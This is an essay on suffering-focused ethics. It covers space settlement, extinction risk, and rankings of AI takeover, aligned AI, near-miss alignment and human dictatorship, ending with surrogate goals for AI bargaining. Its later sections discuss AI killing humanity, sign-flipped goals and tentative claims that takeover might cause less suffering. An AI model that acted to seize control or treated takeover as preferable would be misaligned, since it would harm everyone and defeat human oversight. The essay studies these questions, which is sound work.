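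Baumann doubts that plausible amounts of future suffering span much more than six orders of magnitude. If six orders of magnitude separate the mildest 0.1% of futures from the worst 0.1%, σ is about 2.2, and the worst 1% of futures contain a little under half of all expected suffering. These figures are rough, since he offers the range as a guess.

He also looks at how people treat other dangers. Deaths in war seem to follow a heavily skewed distribution, which makes it reasonable to focus on preventing the largest wars. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their budget on the worst crimes. He concludes that people who want to reduce future suffering should devote a significant share of their resources to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

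Someone who holds a lexical threshold view may want to give worst cases a larger share, because extreme suffering is probably more concentrated in a few futures than suffering in general.

Even if the worst 1% of futures account for most expected suffering, they may not have a common cause. Baumann makes this point about skewed distributions in general in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. One terrible future might result from a war between AI systems, another from a sadistic dictator, and a third from something nobody has thought of. If there are a hundred such causes, preventing one may achieve little, and the worst futures may also be the hardest to change. Baumann therefore thinks someone could accept that the worst cases account for most expected suffering and still prefer measures that would help in many different futures over a bet on one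 scenario.

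## Would a larger future, spread through space, be worse?

Most ways that vast suffering could come about require a very large number of beings, and Earth can support only a limited number. If civilisation spreads to other planets and stars, there could be far more happy lives and far more miserable ones. Longtermists who value happy lives see this as a strong reason to protect humanity, but some people who accept the asymmetry expect settling space to make things worse.

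### How many lives could there be?

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, starts with a humanity that never leaves Earth. He assumes that there are 11 billion lives per century, the population the United Nations projects for 2100, and that humanity lasts a million years, which is within the normal range for a mammal species. That gives about 100 trillion lives. He considers a million years cautious because technology could shorten our future by at most that much, whereas lasting safety could add hundreds of millions of years.

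For the Solar System, he assumes that energy limits the population. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplies Earth's population by two billion and gets roughly 20 quintillion lives per century. A civilisation of that size that lasted 2.5 billion years would contain about 10²⁷ lives. If people settled the Milky Way, they might survive until stars mostly stop forming, about ten trillion years from now.

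Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from this work. The last column below uses the earlier example's assumption that one person in a thousand is miserable.

| Scenario | Future lives | Miserable lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹¹ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁵ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10²⁴ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10³⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10³³ |
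| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴² |

Digital minds raise the numbers because they could turn energy into conscious life more efficiently and live in places that would kill a human.

The largest scenarios account for most of the expected number of future lives, even if they are very unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. Newberry's overall estimate is lower, at about 10³⁰, and falls to about 10²⁸ under extremely pessimistic assumptions about expansion. Nearly all the happy lives longtermists hope for and the miserable ones they fear would therefore be lived away from Earth.

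### The same share of misery at every scale

Suppose again that each happy life contains 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and each miserable life contains 10 of happiness and 60 of suffering. The next table compares the Earth and Milky Way scenarios, leaving out digital minds.

| | Earth (10¹⁴ lives) | Milky Way (10³⁶ lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | +5 × 10¹⁵ | +5 × 10³⁷ |
| Strict reading | −5 × 10¹² | −5 × 10³⁴ |
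| Momentary version, strictly read | −10¹⁵ | −10³⁷ |
| Offsetting reading | neither better nor worse than no people | neither better nor worse than no people |

On the strict reading, the larger future is 10²² times as bad, even though each person in it is no more likely to be miserable. To be no worse than Earth, the Milky Way could contain no more miserable people than Earth does, or one in 10²⁵ of its inhabitants. It is hard to imagine any civilisation making misery that rare.

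On the offsetting reading, the size of the population makes no difference as long as happiness outweighs misery. If misery outweighed happiness, the loss would grow with the population as people settled more planets, as it does on the strict reading. Settlement therefore doesn't itself determine whether the future is bad on the offsetting reading.

Lexical threshold views are the most sensitive to scale. If one life in a trillion fell below the threshold, the Earth scenario would contain a hundred such lives and the Solar System scenario 10¹⁵. Someone who thinks that Earth's whole future might include no life that terrible can't expect the same of a future spread across a galaxy.

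All these figures keep the share of misery constant, which is the assumption most open to challenge. A richer civilisation might nearly abolish misery, or it might find new uses for beings that suffer.

### Tomasik's case against settlement

The essayist Brian Tomasik expects space settlement to increase total suffering. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2023), he recommends working to make a spacefaring future good if it happens, without promoting settlement or opposing other people's plans for it.

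Part of the case that a larger future would be worse is that a civilisation that took its present problems into space would multiply them. The rest of the case depends on who would be in control. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, quote Tomasik's view that humane values have only mild control over events today, so it would be surprising if they had much more in the far future. If he is right, settlers would mostly act for other reasons and create beings that suffer whenever this was useful or convenient.

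His conclusion is about the total amount of suffering. Someone who holds the total view could agree with it and still favour settlement, because happiness might increase far more than suffering.

Human survival might also reduce suffering, since we shrink the habitats of wild animals and might one day learn to help them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most welfare-based theories would probably favour humanity's survival if it stayed on Earth, partly for this reason. But a small chance of spreading wildlife could cancel the benefit. Suppose people would end all wild animal suffering on Earth, but had a one in a million chance of also putting wild animals on a million similar planets, or simulating them in similar numbers. The expected suffering would equal that of one Earth full of wild animals, which is what human extinction would leave.

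### When does preventing extinction do good?

Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets whose prizes are possible futures. A few tickets bring a utopia, many bring great happiness with some serious suffering, and others bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. They conclude that preventing extinction is good by your values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is higher than your exchange rate, the number of units of happiness you think it takes to make up for one unit of suffering.

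If H is expected happiness, S is expected suffering and r is the exchange rate, the future is worth H − rS, which is positive when H/S is greater than r. The ratio has to compare expected totals, because averaging the ratios of different futures would give a small, happy future as much influence as a vast, miserable one. For example, if one future has 1,000 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and an equally likely one has 10,000 of happiness and 100,000 of suffering, the average ratio is about 500, but expected suffering is about nine times expected happiness.

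The answer also depends on whether we assess whole lives or moments. In the example where one person in a thousand is miserable, every thousand people have 59,950 units of happiness and 10,050 of suffering, a ratio of about 6. If we subtract suffering from happiness within each life, the same people have 49,950 units of positive welfare and 50 of negative, a ratio of 999. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 would therefore favour survival if they judged whole lives and oppose it if they judged moments.

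On the strict reading, no finite amount of happiness can offset suffering, so no ratio of happiness to suffering is high enough to keep survival from being worse than extinction. On the offsetting reading, a high ratio can do this, but it can't make survival better than extinction.

The formula also leaves out whatever would happen after our extinction. If that has value E, preventing extinction is worth H − rS − E. Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend survival by arguing that our descendants would make the future better than pessimists expect, and that E is probably negative.

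### Would our descendants want a good future?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first consider a future in which today's world spreads through space, and the result is unclear. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but for every human there are at least 100 million insects and spiders, and many small animals die painfully soon after birth. In their model, this future is good on balance if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but bad if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight. They stress that changing other uncertain inputs could also reverse the result.

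They are more confident about what future people will want. Future people's preferences about other beings could match those we would have after long reflection, be unrelated to them, or be their exact opposite. Future people should have more knowledge, intelligence and time for reflection, which makes a match more likely. If their values instead drift at random, they will almost never end up the exact opposite of ours, because there are so many other things to value. An AI system that only wanted paperclips wouldn't care about flourishing lives, but it wouldn't particularly want to ruin them.

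Indifference can still do great harm, as it does in factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz answer that some people will use their resources to create minds designed for great happiness, while far fewer will create minds designed for misery. A mind designed for feeling would produce much more welfare per unit of energy than a mind designed for work, so the happy minds could outweigh all the suffering caused by neglect. They also suggest that designed minds might escape a bias that evolution gave animals. Animals cut pain short and prolong pleasure, so they probably need a more intense pain than pleasure to learn an equally important lesson.

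Critics with suffering-focused views reply that this argument depends on counting created happiness as a good. If it isn't one, only the minds that suffer matter, even if they are a minority. They also doubt that reflection will lead future people to worry about suffering. Cultures that think life is worth spreading tend to outlast cultures that don't, so the people who settle space will probably be those least troubled by the suffering that comes with it. Past moral progress hasn't prevented new harms. A prediction in 1921 that better values would keep human-caused suffering from growing much would have been badly wrong, because industrial farming was about to expand.

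The reply is decisive on the strict reading but much weaker on the offsetting reading, where Brauner and Grosse-Holz need only show that happiness will exceed misery, weighted by the exchange rate r. Their argument gives some reason to expect this if r is close to 1. The critics' best point in that case, which Althaus and Gloor also make, is that suffering may be easier to produce than a good life. Good futures would then be rarer than people's good intentions suggest.

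### Could wiser people decide later?

If we aren't sure whether settling space would be good, surviving could let better-informed future people decide, whereas extinction would remove that choice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this advantage option value, and they think it is smaller than one might hope. To avoid a bad settlement, future people would have to understand what it would be like, have good values, act on them despite the economic gains from expanding, and coordinate well enough that nobody left anyway.

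They illustrate the problem with invented numbers for the value of settlement, treating all four cases as equally likely.

| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| If preventing suffering has priority | −100 | −10 |
| If happiness also counts | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good people would call off settlement on learning that preventing suffering had priority, the −10 would become 0 and the average would rise to −1.25. It would still be negative because the largest loss comes from indifferent people, who wouldn't call anything off. In a separate model, where the value of the future almost certainly lies between −0.9 and 0.9, the option is worth 0.07.

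The suffering-focused critics agree that option value is small. They add that survival also gives malevolent or indifferent rulers the chance to take permanent control, and that a decision to stop might come too late, because a civilisation already spreading would be very hard to halt.

Option value does matter to people who doubt their own moral views more than they doubt that future people will reflect well. Someone who is 60% confident in the asymmetry, and trusts future people to think it through, has a reason to let them choose. If that person were sure of the asymmetry, waiting would teach them only about facts, not about morality.

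### Who would settle space instead?

If humanity died out, other animals might evolve a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that Earth has left, or aliens might settle the region we would have settled. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the values of these civilisations to be further from ours than our descendants' values would be. They conclude that a pessimist about human settlement should be even more pessimistic about the alternatives, and therefore less opposed to our survival. The implication for optimists is less clear, since a good alien civilisation would make our extinction less of a loss.

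This argument makes survival better for the pessimist only if the alternative is bad enough to make up for the chance that it never happens. If p is the probability that someone else settles space after we are gone, and x is how many times as bad as us they would be, then px must be greater than 1. With a 30% probability, they would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. If they also started so late that they reached only half as much space, they would have to be more than 6.7 times as bad.

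We have little evidence for figures like these, because we know of only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to strangers and, in part, to animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that civilisations with alien values might produce less of what we care about, both good and bad.

Uncontrolled AI differs from the other possible settlers because it could be what kills humanity. Someone who hopes that extinction would keep space empty therefore can't count on it if AI is the cause. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think nearly everyone should prefer settlement by people with human values, while the critics tentatively suggest that AI systems with no interest in us might cause slightly less suffering.

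### Could settlers relieve suffering that already exists?

The universe may already contain suffering that only an advanced civilisation could reach. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that this gives people who care mainly about suffering a reason of their own to want humanity to survive. Their estimate, which they describe as wild guesses, goes as follows:

1. There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains many beings, or other things, that we would care about after reflection.
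2. If it does, settlers will spend 25% of their altruistic resources on relieving the harm they find.
3. For every 40 units of resources that settlers spend altruistically, they spend one unit on deliberately doing the opposite.
4. A unit of resources creates as much suffering when people spend it on harm as it removes when they spend it on relief.

The relief is then about 20% × 25% = 5% of what these resources could achieve, and the new harm is one fortieth, or 2.5%. On these numbers, settlement would remove twice as much suffering as it would create, though they call this an upper limit because settlers might run out of suffering to relieve.

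The critics accept everything except the ratio of 40 to 1, which they think should be 10 to 1 at most because some well-meaning people would increase suffering by spreading life as widely as possible. At 10 to 1, the relief is about 4.5% and the harm is 10%, so settlement creates more than twice as much suffering as it removes. The break-even ratio is about 20 to 1, and nobody has enough evidence to say whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

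The estimate also counts deliberate harm but leaves out new suffering that arises as a by-product, although most of the settlers' resources might go to projects that are neither kind nor cruel. If such projects use ten times as many resources as the altruists and the cruel combined, and each unit creates only 0.25% as much suffering as a unit spent on deliberate harm, that adds another 2.5%, and the benefit disappears even at 40 to 1. The argument therefore requires that settlers are rarely cruel and that they keep by-product suffering very rare.

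### Could we know whether the future is good on balance?

So many considerations bear on this question that people can easily reach the answer they prefer by choosing a few. Anthis tries to avoid this by listing six arguments for expecting human expansion to be good, six for expecting it to be bad, and eleven that could point either way. Several come in opposing pairs. People mostly intend good rather than harm, but they also seek power, status and revenge. Factory farming might be evidence that the worst harms are unintended, or that they are intended, since people could end it and choose not to.

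One of his pairs matters especially for digital minds. If beings that can suffer usually have the power to protect themselves, they will leave or change whatever hurts them. But if the most numerous beings are small, strange and politically powerless, cooperation among the powerful may do no more for them than it does for farmed animals.

Anthis holds the total view but prefers to work on the quality of future lives rather than their number, partly because he gives expansion low scores. He also says that if someone is convinced that creating happy people doesn't matter, this argument arguably outweighs all the others. That is right on the strict reading of the asymmetry but not on the offsetting one.

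*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, is more sceptical. In its strong form, it argues that we know nothing about whether the world will be good or bad on balance thousands or millions of years from now. Its evidence comes from shorter forecasts. In the political scientist Philip Tetlock's research, the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead, and many demographers distrust population forecasts beyond thirty years. If we know nothing, the preprint argues, we should treat a good future and an equally bad one as equally likely, so the expected value of the future is zero. The only remaining reason to prevent extinction is to save the people it would kill, and on that basis some global health charities do more good per dollar than preventing extinction does.

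This calculation assumes that happiness and misery can cancel out. Suppose the future is equally likely to have total welfare of +X or −X. On the strict reading, the good future is worth nothing at best and the bad one is worth −X or less, so the average is −X/2 or lower. Someone with no idea whether the far future will be good or bad would therefore want to prevent it on the strict reading, but would be indifferent to it on the total view.

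The claim that we are completely ignorant seems too strong, however. Even if we can't predict economic growth in thirty years, we have some evidence that beings with power over their own lives will try to avoid misery, since nearly every animal avoids pain when it can. The preprint also describes a weak form of cluelessness, on which we know a little and should lower our estimates to reflect how little. This view is easier to accept. On it, the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on how many people we expect in the future, which depends in part on whether they spread through space.

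### Which facts would change the verdict?

Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether aliens exist, how often settlers would be cruel, and whether digital workers would suffer. Others are about values, such as whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones and, if so, at what ratio.

The ratio of happiness to suffering depends on both facts and value judgments. There is no natural unit for comparing a joy with a pain, so Althaus and Gloor argue that a ratio means nothing until we state how we are comparing them. Two people could agree about everything that will ever happen and still report ratios of 10 and 0.1. The weight we give an insect similarly depends partly on whether insects are conscious and partly on how much a faint experience matters.

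The table below compares a settled future with an empty universe, giving happiness and misery equal weight, and lists the facts that would change each verdict.

| View | A settled future with a few miserable people | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | better than an empty universe | more misery than happiness |
| Offsetting reading | neither better nor worse | more misery than happiness |
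| Strict reading | worse | settlers prevent more misery than they create |
| Momentary version, strictly read | worse | settlers prevent more suffering than their own civilisation contains |

On the strict views, better evidence that future people will be happy is almost irrelevant. Survival can be the better outcome only because of what would happen without human settlement, such as suffering elsewhere going unrelieved or something worse taking our place. Uncontrolled AI is the alternative that people alive today can do most about. Whether it would be worse depends on what the AI would build.

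## How do asymmetric views rank AI takeover against an aligned future?

An AI that took control of civilisation might build nothing that can feel, or it might fill space with minds that suffer. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If it fails, the result could be far less suffering than if it succeeds, or far more. Althaus and Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, note that even futures where humans go extinct could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

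Six outcomes cover the main possibilities. Suppose every populated future contains 100 trillion sentient beings after the present generation, each with a welfare level of 50 or −50. The shares of miserable lives below are only illustrative.

1. Dead world: an AI kills everyone and creates no minds.
2. Empty expansion: an AI kills everyone and spreads through space with machines that feel nothing.
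3. Populated takeover: an AI kills everyone and runs 100 trillion sentient beings for its own purposes, and 60% of them are miserable.
4. Aligned future: AI systems do what people intend, people now alive live out their lives, and 0.1% of the later population is miserable.
5. Near miss: the AI's goals are almost right and people now alive survive, but the error makes 90% of later lives miserable.
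6. Permanent dictatorship: a human ruler uses AI to make his regime last, and 10% of later lives are miserable. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that such a ruler might even scan his brain and leave a digital copy of himself in charge.

Killing the eight billion people now alive counts as a loss of 200 billion units, at the earlier figure of 25 units each. A dictatorship or a near miss would harm them too, but that harm is tiny compared with the other numbers, so the table leaves it out. Scores are in trillions of units, relative to a world in which people now alive finish their lives and nobody comes after them.

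| Outcome | Total view | Offsetting reading | Strict reading | Momentary version, strictly read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead world | −0.2 (joint 3rd) | unranked against the aligned future and the dictatorship | −0.2 (joint 1st) | −0.2 (joint 1st) |
| Empty expansion | −0.2 (joint 3rd) | same as the dead world | −0.2 (joint 1st) | −0.2 (joint 1st) |
| Aligned future | +4,990 (1st) | best populated future | −5 (3rd) | −1,005 (3rd) |
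| Permanent dictatorship | +4,000 (2nd) | second-best populated future | −500 (4th) | −1,500 (4th) |
| Populated takeover | −1,000 (5th) | worse than all of the above | −3,000 (5th) | −4,000 (5th) |
| Near miss | −4,000 (6th) | worst | −4,500 (6th) | −5,500 (6th) |

All four views rank the populated futures in the same order and disagree only about where the two empty futures belong. On the total view, the happy lives in the aligned future and the dictatorship make both far better than an empty universe. On the offsetting reading, happy lives can't make a future better than an empty one, so neither future is better or worse than an empty one. On the strict reading, the few miserable lives in the aligned future make it worse than the empty futures.

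The momentary version ranks the futures in the same order as the strict reading, but separates them by different amounts. The dictatorship is a hundred times as bad as the aligned future on the strict reading, but only one and a half times as bad on the momentary version. This is because most of the suffering in both futures is the ordinary suffering of happy people, which the momentary version counts. Someone who holds the momentary version therefore has less reason to care which of these two futures we get, and more reason to care whether the future has people in it at all.

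### What could lift the aligned future above an empty one?

On the strict reading, the deaths of everyone now alive count for less than the misery of 100 billion people in the aligned future. The aligned future would rank above takeover if fewer than four billion of its people, or one in 25,000, were miserable. With 10²⁴ future people, misery would have to be rarer than one in 250 trillion. On the momentary version, even a future with no miserable lives would have to keep average suffering below 0.002 units per life, or two of the earlier pinpricks, to rank above takeover.

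Aligned AI might also give people now alive much longer and better lives than they expect. If each of them gained 600 units, twelve times the welfare of a happy life in this example, the aligned future would rank equal to the dead world on the strict reading. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, considers this possibility for views that focus on existing people. He observes that many people don't prioritize extreme longevity when asked about their goals, though they may not believe it is possible.

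The offsetting reading leaves the aligned future and the dead world unranked because of greedy neutrality, under which adding happy people can cancel out the gain to people now alive. But on Thomas's wide, hard view, which is about what we ought to choose, we ought to choose the aligned future for the sake of people already here. The eight billion people now alive exist under either option and lose 200 billion units of welfare if the AI kills them. The later population has positive expected welfare, so it counts neither for nor against the aligned future.

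An aligned civilisation might also relieve suffering elsewhere. To rank above the empty futures, it would have to prevent 96 billion lives at −50 on the strict reading, or the suffering in about 17 trillion such lives on the momentary version. Gloor thinks that failures to relieve suffering elsewhere probably matter less than the suffering that settlers would cause, since the observable universe looks empty. He mentions one exception, in which an aligned superintelligence bargains with AI systems elsewhere in the universe to get them to reduce suffering.

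An AI that felt nothing and cared about nothing we value could also end suffering by accident. If it took planets apart for materials, it would kill any animals living there, as it would kill wild animals on Earth. Someone who holds a strict view should then prefer the empty expansion to the dead world. On the total view, the expansion could be worse if a happy civilisation would otherwise have settled the same space.

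### Would an indifferent AI create minds that suffer?

In practice, we have to compare the aligned future with a takeover that might leave either a populated future or an empty one. Let q be the probability that a takeover leads to the populated future in the table. The strict reading favours the aligned future if q is more than about 0.16%, or one in 600. The momentary version favours it only if q is more than 25%.

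Gloor argues we can't be confident that a future after an AI takeover would contain no sentient beings. The AI's workforce might include overseers and scientists that can feel, and an AI that gave no weight to suffering would create suffering minds for even the slightest benefit. He expects such futures to contain vast amounts of both happiness and suffering because they would involve so much goal-directed activity. The risk of suffering may be higher if many AI systems compete and none takes full control, since each would have to model the others and react quickly, which might require the kind of thinking that produces feelings.

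Another argument is that these minds would feel more pain than pleasure. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions produce specific responses to specific problems, while positive emotions build resources that may be useful later. Fear makes you run, for example, while joy makes you play and explore, which builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI designing workers to be obedient would need the specific responses but might have no use for workers who build up resources of their own. It might therefore give them negative emotions and few positive ones.

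This is speculative, since it extends a theory about human emotions to minds that nobody has built, and a designer might get the same responses without any feelings. But it gives some reason to think that more than half of the lives in a populated takeover could be miserable. Above half, such a future is worse than an empty one on both the total view and the offsetting reading. If only 30% of the lives were miserable, the populated takeover would score +2,000 trillion on the total view, above both empty futures, and the offsetting reading would leave it unranked against them. On the strict reading, it would still be 300 times as bad as the aligned future.

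The argument for ranking takeover above an aligned future is that people care about creating minds, while most possible AI goals don't include it. People want children, pets, wildlife and games with convincing characters, and an AI that served them would supply all of these. An AI that wanted only to build some object would create minds only when they were useful. On the strict reading, the takeover would be better than the aligned future if the AI ran fewer than about 96 billion miserable beings, even if it ran no happy ones. The abstract of an essay on AI and suffering in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy* leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering in expectation.

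If digital minds can't suffer, q is probably close to zero and the future after a takeover would almost certainly be empty. Gloor thinks that even a 5% chance that they can suffer would greatly change the expected amount of suffering. In this example, a q of 5% is thirty times the threshold at which the strict reading favours alignment, but only a fifth of the threshold for the momentary version. Gloor's 5% and any value of q are judgements, because nobody has data on what a superintelligent AI would build.

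### How far do wide person-affecting views agree with the total view?

Greaves and MacAskill claim that wide person-affecting views tend to agree with the total view about AI catastrophes. In the example, this holds if the takeover is populated, because the aligned future and the takeover then have the same population and everyone in one has a match in the other. Average welfare is 49.9 in the aligned future and −10 in the takeover, so both views favor the aligned future by about 5,990 trillion units.

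The total and wide views no longer agree closely if the takeover is empty. The total view then counts the loss of 4,990 trillion units of happiness, while the wide view counts only the deaths of the eight billion, a loss of 0.2 trillion units. How closely the views agree about takeover in general therefore depends on q.

| Probability that a takeover is populated (q) | Loss on the total view, in trillions | Loss on the wide view, in trillions | Wide view's loss as a share of the total view's |
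|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,990 | 5,990 | 100% |
| 50% | 5,490 | 2,995 | 55% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 60 | 1% |

Even at 1%, the loss on the wide view is 300 times as great as the loss from the deaths of everyone now alive. So Greaves and MacAskill are right that a wide view gives a strong reason to prevent a takeover, as long as q isn't tiny. But unlike someone who holds the total view, someone who holds a wide view has to consider whether the AI would create minds.

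### When alignment almost succeeds

In a near miss, an AI's goals are close enough to human values to involve creating many minds, but they contain an error that makes those minds suffer. Gloor describes several ways this could happen:

- The AI faithfully adopts its makers' values, but the makers are cruel or foolish. They might hate some group of people, or give every living person vast resources to use without rules, including the few who enjoy hurting others.
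- The makers fix a definition of suffering too early, and the AI ignores minds that people would have come to care about, such as digital minds resembling insects.
- The AI pursues a goal such as making as many happy minds as possible, but its makers have misunderstood what happiness requires. It then creates the largest possible number of minds in conditions that make some of them suffer.
- An AI that shares human values faces threats to create suffering from rivals that don't share them.

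Values don't have to be monstrous to cause this kind of harm. Sotala and Gloor give the example of Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought it might cause "improper" sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from that society might have enforced the same priority forever. They also describe a simpler error, in which an AI has a full description of what people value and tries to maximise it, but a small mistake reverses the sign and makes the AI pursue whatever people value least.

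Gloor thinks most failures of this kind would cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals, but a few could be exceptionally bad. The 90% in the table represents one of those few. Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, warns that promoting your own values can sometimes make the future worse by those same values. He discusses a "Laffer-type curve" for alignment research, after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as the tax rate goes up. If suffering follows a similar curve, it would rise as AI goals get closer to ours and fall only when they are nearly right.

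The curve matters because alignment work may turn some takeovers into aligned futures and others into near misses. The next table uses the scores from the six outcomes to show how many near misses alignment work could produce for each aligned future before it did more harm than good.

| q | Total view | Strict reading | Momentary version, strictly read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
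| 10% | 1.3 | 0.07 | none, because the aligned future is already worse than the takeover |

On the total view, alignment work is worth doing even if it produces slightly more disasters than successes. On the strict reading, it is worth doing only if it produces at least two successes per near miss when q is 50%, or fourteen when q is 10%. The offsetting reading gives no minimum ratio because it leaves some of these outcomes unranked.

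These figures assume that AI would otherwise have goals unrelated to ours. But AI companies already train their systems to follow human instructions, and they would continue to do so if every researcher worried about suffering stopped working on alignment. If AI would already have roughly human values by default, more careful work might mainly turn near misses into successes. But the remaining errors could be the dangerous kind, and fixing most of them might not be enough. It is unclear where we are on the curve, and this matters more for the strict reading than for the total view.

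### Gloor's verdict on alignment

Gloor applies his analysis to what he calls downside-focused views, which in practice recommend making bad things less likely instead of making good things more likely. They include most asymmetric views, as well as views that value happiness but consider extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important. A future in which 99% of people thrive and 1% live in constant misery looks nearly ideal on upside-focused views, which have the opposite priority, but well on the way towards the worst futures on strongly downside-focused views.

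His main reason to favour alignment is that an AI whose goals include concern for suffering would make small sacrifices to avoid it. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, and build workers that are slightly less efficient but happy most of the time. It would therefore avoid most of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause. Sotala and Gloor similarly call superintelligence a possible cure, since a single aligned AI with lasting control could stop others from creating suffering through competition or cruelty, which no government can do reliably.

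Against this, Gloor sets the risk of near misses. He concludes that alignment work is "roughly neutral or slightly positive" for downside-focused views if the people doing it pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they pay close attention. The precautions he has in mind include:

- keeping AI systems open to correction, so that people have longer to find mistakes;
- basing an AI's decisions on what a human overseer would approve after long thought;
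- starting with systems of limited impact that make the world more stable, and not trying to give early systems a complete account of human values;
- studying how AI systems can bargain without carrying out threats.

He expects many alignment researchers to take such precautions anyway, because they also make success more likely. Much of his optimism depends on this expectation, which is weaker if developers are in a hurry. He acknowledges that the two perspectives may diverge more when people expect advanced AI soon.

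Gloor's July 2021 update of the article keeps this verdict. He estimated that a realistic near-paradise spread through space was about 40 times less likely than the wide range of futures in which space is settled but there is much less happiness. In a later reply to a reader, he said that very good outcomes seem much more likely than very bad ones, because future people would try to bring them about, whereas the worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways. These statements are compatible if most futures lie in between. He also called the division into upside-focused and downside-focused views crude, since some plausible views may not fit on the spectrum.

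A more recent paper, *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, argues that aligning powerful AI with society's present values "would not amount to genuine moral alignment", because it could lock in moral blind spots that allow large-scale suffering. If people kept treating farmed animals as they do now, or treated digital workers the same way, an aligned future could have as large a share of misery as the dictatorship in the table. The total view would still rank such a future far above an empty universe if the happy lives were as numerous as in the example. On the strict reading, it would be better than a takeover only if q were more than one in six.

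### Is a human dictator worse than an AI?

In the example, permanent rule by a human dictator is better than an AI takeover on the strict reading only if the takeover has more than a one in six chance of being populated, the same threshold as before. On the momentary version, that chance must be above about 37%. On the total view, the dictatorship is better than either kind of takeover, because nine in ten of its people are happy.

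In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) argues that human takeover is plausibly the worse of the two. He thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that the AI models of the time were nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

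However, the LessWrong discussion of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* includes the point that a takeover is evidence that whoever seized power has much worse values than average, and that we know far less about what AI values will be than about human values. Suppose human values score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 3. The average AI is then better than the average human, but the worst 1% of AIs score below about −6, while the worst 1% of humans score below about −2.3. If takeovers come from the worst cases, the AI that takes over could be much worse than the human who does.

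On asymmetric views, the quality of a ruler's values matters less than whether they lead the ruler to create beings who suffer. An AI that cares only about paperclips has terrible values by human standards, but it may fill space with machines that feel nothing. A human ruler is more likely to want followers, as Greaves and MacAskill point out, and may also want enemies to punish. Someone who holds the strict reading could therefore agree that the AI's values are worse and still prefer its rule. But if the AI needed vast numbers of sentient workers and most of them suffered, all four views would favor the human ruler unless his regime made a larger share of its people miserable.

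## Which work on AI does a focus on suffering favour?

Someone who accepts the strict reading will look for work that makes the worst outcomes less likely whether or not alignment succeeds. Researchers have proposed five kinds of such work: preventing destructive conflict between AI systems, keeping cruel dispositions out of trained models, keeping cruel people from controlling AI, protecting digital minds, and designing systems so that their failures don't produce suffering.

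### Threats and surrogate goals

Threats between AI systems could lead to vast suffering even if none of the systems is cruel. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she and Bob both lose.

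A surrogate goal is an extra goal that Bob gives his agent so that threats target something he doesn't care about. For example, he can make the agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

| | Bob's agent gives in | Bob's agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens attack ads | Alice +50, Bob −50 | Alice −10, Bob −100 |
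| Alice threatens to burn money | Alice +50, Bob −50 | Alice −10, Bob 0 |

Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 40% of the time. Alice expects 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14 units whichever threat she makes. Bob expects to lose 80 units if she threatens the advertisements but only 20 if she threatens to burn money. If burning money costs Alice 9 units instead of 10, she expects 14.6 and prefers that threat, so both of them gain.

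Now suppose that Alice threatens to create a million digital minds in agony, rather than threatening to run advertisements. The surrogate goal leaves the bargaining almost unchanged, but refusing her demand no longer leads to agony.

Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but this would make Alice worse off, and she might try to commit to her threat first. With a surrogate goal, Bob doesn't have to judge how strong Alice's position is, but Alice has to believe that the agent really cares about burnt money. If she suspects that it doesn't, she will go back to the advertisements.

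Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can behave as Bob's agent should. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spread rumours about him. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The aim was for the model to give in to the threat to burn money exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary threat.

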